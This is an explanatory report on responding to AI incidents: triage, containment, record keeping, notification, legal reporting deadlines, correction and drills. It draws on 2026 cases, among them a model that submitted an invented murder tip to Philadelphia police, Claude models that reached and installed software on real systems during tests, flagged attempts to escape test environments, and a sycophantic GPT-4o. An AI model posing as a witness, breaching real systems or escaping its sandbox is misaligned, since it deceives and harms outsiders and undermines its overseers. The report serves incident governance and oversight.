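| Notice to those affected | Their identities, if the logs contain them | Contact details and a draft message |
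| Reporting | Dates and technical facts | A list of the laws that apply and what starts each deadline |
| Correction | Signs that the fault has stopped | Tests that the corrected system must pass |
| Review | A timeline of events | An independent reviewer, and money to act on the findings |

Triage means separating real incidents from false alarms and deciding which to handle first. When there are too few staff, an alarm that is raised instantly can take days to confirm. If each of the 24 false alarms a day from the dashboard takes an hour to check, and one person checks eight a day, the backlog grows by 16 a day. A real alarm that arrives after a week joins a queue of 112 and waits 14 days if staff handle alarms in order of arrival. Hiring two more people would only stop the queue from growing, while hiring three would clear it in two weeks. Raising the alarm threshold until fewer than eight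 alarms arrive a day would also clear it, but would reduce detection power.

Rating severity is difficult because no common scale exists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions, monitoring practices and reporting schemes from regulators and independent groups, and found them inconsistent at every stage. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts an event as an AI incident only if it has caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. The false tip did no known harm, so it would probably count only under the database's definition.

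Leaving out near misses discards useful evidence. A spam filter stopped this tip, but a later one might reach a detective. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries formally collect near misses to detect danger, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Two parties can also rate the same facts differently. In its report on the case, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic was judging what had happened and what it implied about the model, whereas the police were judging a false statement in a murder case. A hospital could record both kinds of judgment by scoring each incident separately for actual harm and for the harm that was reasonably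 possible.

### Containing a fault before confirming it

Responders can contain a fault by rolling the system back to an earlier version, restricting what it can do or shutting it down. Rollback suits a fault introduced by an update, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Rollback would not have helped after the scanner update, because the mammogram model had not changed. A hospital that rents a chatbot can roll it back only if the provider still offers the old model. Restriction keeps most of the service running. If the booking chatbot seems to be disclosing appointments, staff can cut its connection to the booking system and let it keep answering general questions. Shutdown is technically the simplest option, but patients then need another way to get through, such as a phone line with enough people to answer it.

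Waiting for confirmation before containing a fault lets harm continue, while acting at once means interrupting a service that may be working properly. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, h the harm per hour if it is, and c the cost of containment per hour, in the same units as the harm. Containing the fault straight away is worthwhile if

p × h > c.

Suppose one in ten alarms of this kind is real, and a real fault discloses five patients' appointments an hour. Cutting the booking connection then prevents an average of 0.5 disclosures an hour. If it also causes 60 extra phone calls an hour, that is 120 extra calls for each disclosure prevented. Managers can decide in advance whether that is acceptable, and should not leave a nurse on night duty to decide it alone.

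AI agents can act too fast for incident response to wait for a meeting. Fortune (2026) reported in July that during one of the Anthropic cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real systems by mistake, a software package was online for about an hour and was installed on 15 real computer systems, an average of about one every four minutes.

Both companies have since automated part of the response. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. A pause after 30 minutes would have come too late for about half of the 15 installations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool that acts sooner. When it flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action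 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The tool's effectiveness depends on how it defines what to block. For example, it also looks for unexpected internet access, but the test that produced the false tip was meant to use live web pages.

### Keeping records and telling people

Investigators need the context of a faulty output as well as the output itself. Sidhu and colleagues divide the context worth keeping into technical records, such as an agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, and organisational records, such as design changes, known risks and who approved what. Organisational records are easy to forget because servers don't log them automatically.

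Containment can destroy evidence. If staff overwrite a faulty version when they roll back, nobody can reproduce the fault afterwards. It is safer to copy the model version, system prompt, settings and recent logs before containment, if this takes only minutes and nobody is in immediate danger. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

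Old records can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found three intrusions into real systems by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed one set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth intrusion there, which had happened in January. If Anthropic had kept these logs for only 30 days, that evidence would have been gone.

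The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for review by Claude. The search found all four known intrusions again and no others as severe. This is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed none, because a search that misses half of all such intrusions would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. A search for intrusions could easily miss the tip, because the model had filled in a public form without breaking into anything.

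Notifying the people affected matters because they often do not know that anything has happened. None of the organisations in the first three intrusions had detected them before Anthropic made contact, and at the end of July the company was still trying to reach one of them, Fortune reported. Notification can also produce evidence. Once the Philadelphia police knew what to look for, they found the tip in their own records and could confirm what had happened to it.

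To find the tip and disregard it, the police needed only the website, the time of submission and a warning that the content was invented. A short preliminary notice on 28 or 29 September would have given them that, with a fuller account to follow. The main argument for finishing the technical review first is that an early notice may contain mistakes, but this one would have needed little detail. A company facing several incidents at once may have good reason to check how many organisations are involved, but it can send the first notices while it does so.

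### When the reporting deadlines start

Notifying the people affected is separate from reporting to the authorities. Three recent laws require such reports within fixed periods, and Sidhu and colleagues compare what the laws count as an incident. The starting points of the periods, given in the last column, come from the laws, except for New York's, which needs some explanation.

| Law | What an organisation must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
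|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or altered frontier model or from loss of control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer that raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
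| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or had enough information to reasonably believe one had occurred. When the governor signed it that December, her office described the period as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. These starting points could differ by the full time a developer takes to confirm an incident, so a cautious developer would plan for the earlier one.

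An unconfirmed alarm does not by itself start any of these reporting periods. A rise in the mammogram model's recall rate is not a serious incident until it appears to have harmed somebody. But none of the laws lets an organisation wait for a full explanation before reporting. The Article 73 periods in the table are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. In California, "discovering" an incident seems to require more than an alarm but less than a known cause. Staff should therefore record when they learned each fact, because a regulator may later ask when they went from suspecting an incident to knowing about it.

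The false tip would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws, since it injured nobody and caused none of the other harms they list. If it had been reportable, and the reporting period had started on 28 September, a 72-hour period would have ended on 1 October and a 15-day period on 13 October. Notice on 7 October would have met only the longer deadline. The 72 days before 28 September would not have counted towards either. A deadline that starts at discovery gives an organisation no incentive to look for problems, so a company with a poor monitor could meet every deadline for years. The EU's separate duty to monitor, in Article 72, will partly close this gap once the postponed rules for high-risk systems start.

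On 9 October, White House officials made a broader demand, saying that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The text they reproduce does not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" runs from the event, the alarm or its confirmation.

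Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. The Philadelphia incident could have ended on 18 July, when the model submitted the tip, or on the day Anthropic cut off internet access. It lasted minutes or months, depending on which date is used. Sidhu and colleagues propose their own monitoring guidelines and reporting template as starting points for common rules. They leave some problems open, including how much an organisation should have to explain in its first report, when it knows least about the cause.

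### Correcting the cause and reviewing the response

Correction has to address both the fault and the harm it has already done. For the mammogram model, that means recalibrating the threshold and going back to the women who were recalled needlessly. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tooling that blocked all of the disclosed cases in tests. That result is necessary, but Anthropic already knew those cases, so a better measure would be the share of new and different attempts the tooling blocks and the share of legitimate actions it blocks by mistake.

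Reviewers examine why the incident happened and why the response took as long as it did. Sidhu and colleagues sort the possible causes of incidents involving AI agents into the system (such as its training data), its context (such as its tools and instructions) and errors in how it interpreted the task. In the Philadelphia case, the context included live web pages and instructions that allowed form submissions. Anthropic's explanation, that the model appeared to be producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, belongs in the third group. Each explanation suggests a different correction. Blocking form submissions would have stopped the tip even if Anthropic's explanation is wrong, which is a good reason to make that change first.

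Reviewers also have to decide how to count incidents. The 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. An annual chart of incidents is hard to interpret unless the organisation has chosen a counting rule beforehand. An outside reviewer is useful here too. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

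### What exercises and drills add

A hospital with a year of perfect monitoring records and no incidents doesn't know how long it would take to contain one. It can measure that time only by practising. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond talk through an invented incident. This costs little and soon reveals whether two managers each think the other has the authority to shut the chatbot down, or whether the only person with the password is on holiday, but it doesn't test whether the shutdown switch works.

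Staff need a rollback drill in which they actually restore the previous version, check that it gives correct answers and record how long this takes. The drill may show that the provider has retired the old model, or that a hospital's old system prompt brings back a twelve-hour fasting rule the hospital has since corrected. Running the drill on a copy of the service, or at a quiet hour, limits the disruption if it goes wrong.

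A planted alarm tests every step of the response. The hospital's security team could make the booking chatbot try to export a list of invented patients at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the staff on duty. The team would record when the alarm went off, when somebody recognised the attempt as a genuine breach of the rules, when that person cut the connection, and when a draft notice was ready to send. These times would show how long it takes to detect, confirm, contain and notify. The same method can test an automatic pause, including whether the agent really stops.

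Drills are too few to give precise failure rates. If ten out of ten practice rollbacks finish within an hour, the true share of rollbacks that would take longer or fail could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Drills are mainly useful for finding particular defects, which a single failed drill is enough to reveal. Announced drills also tend to make the response look better than it is, because people prepare for them.

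Exercises cover only the events their planners imagine, and few planners would have thought of an invented murder tip. Published accounts of other organisations' incidents and near misses are an easy source of less obvious scenarios.
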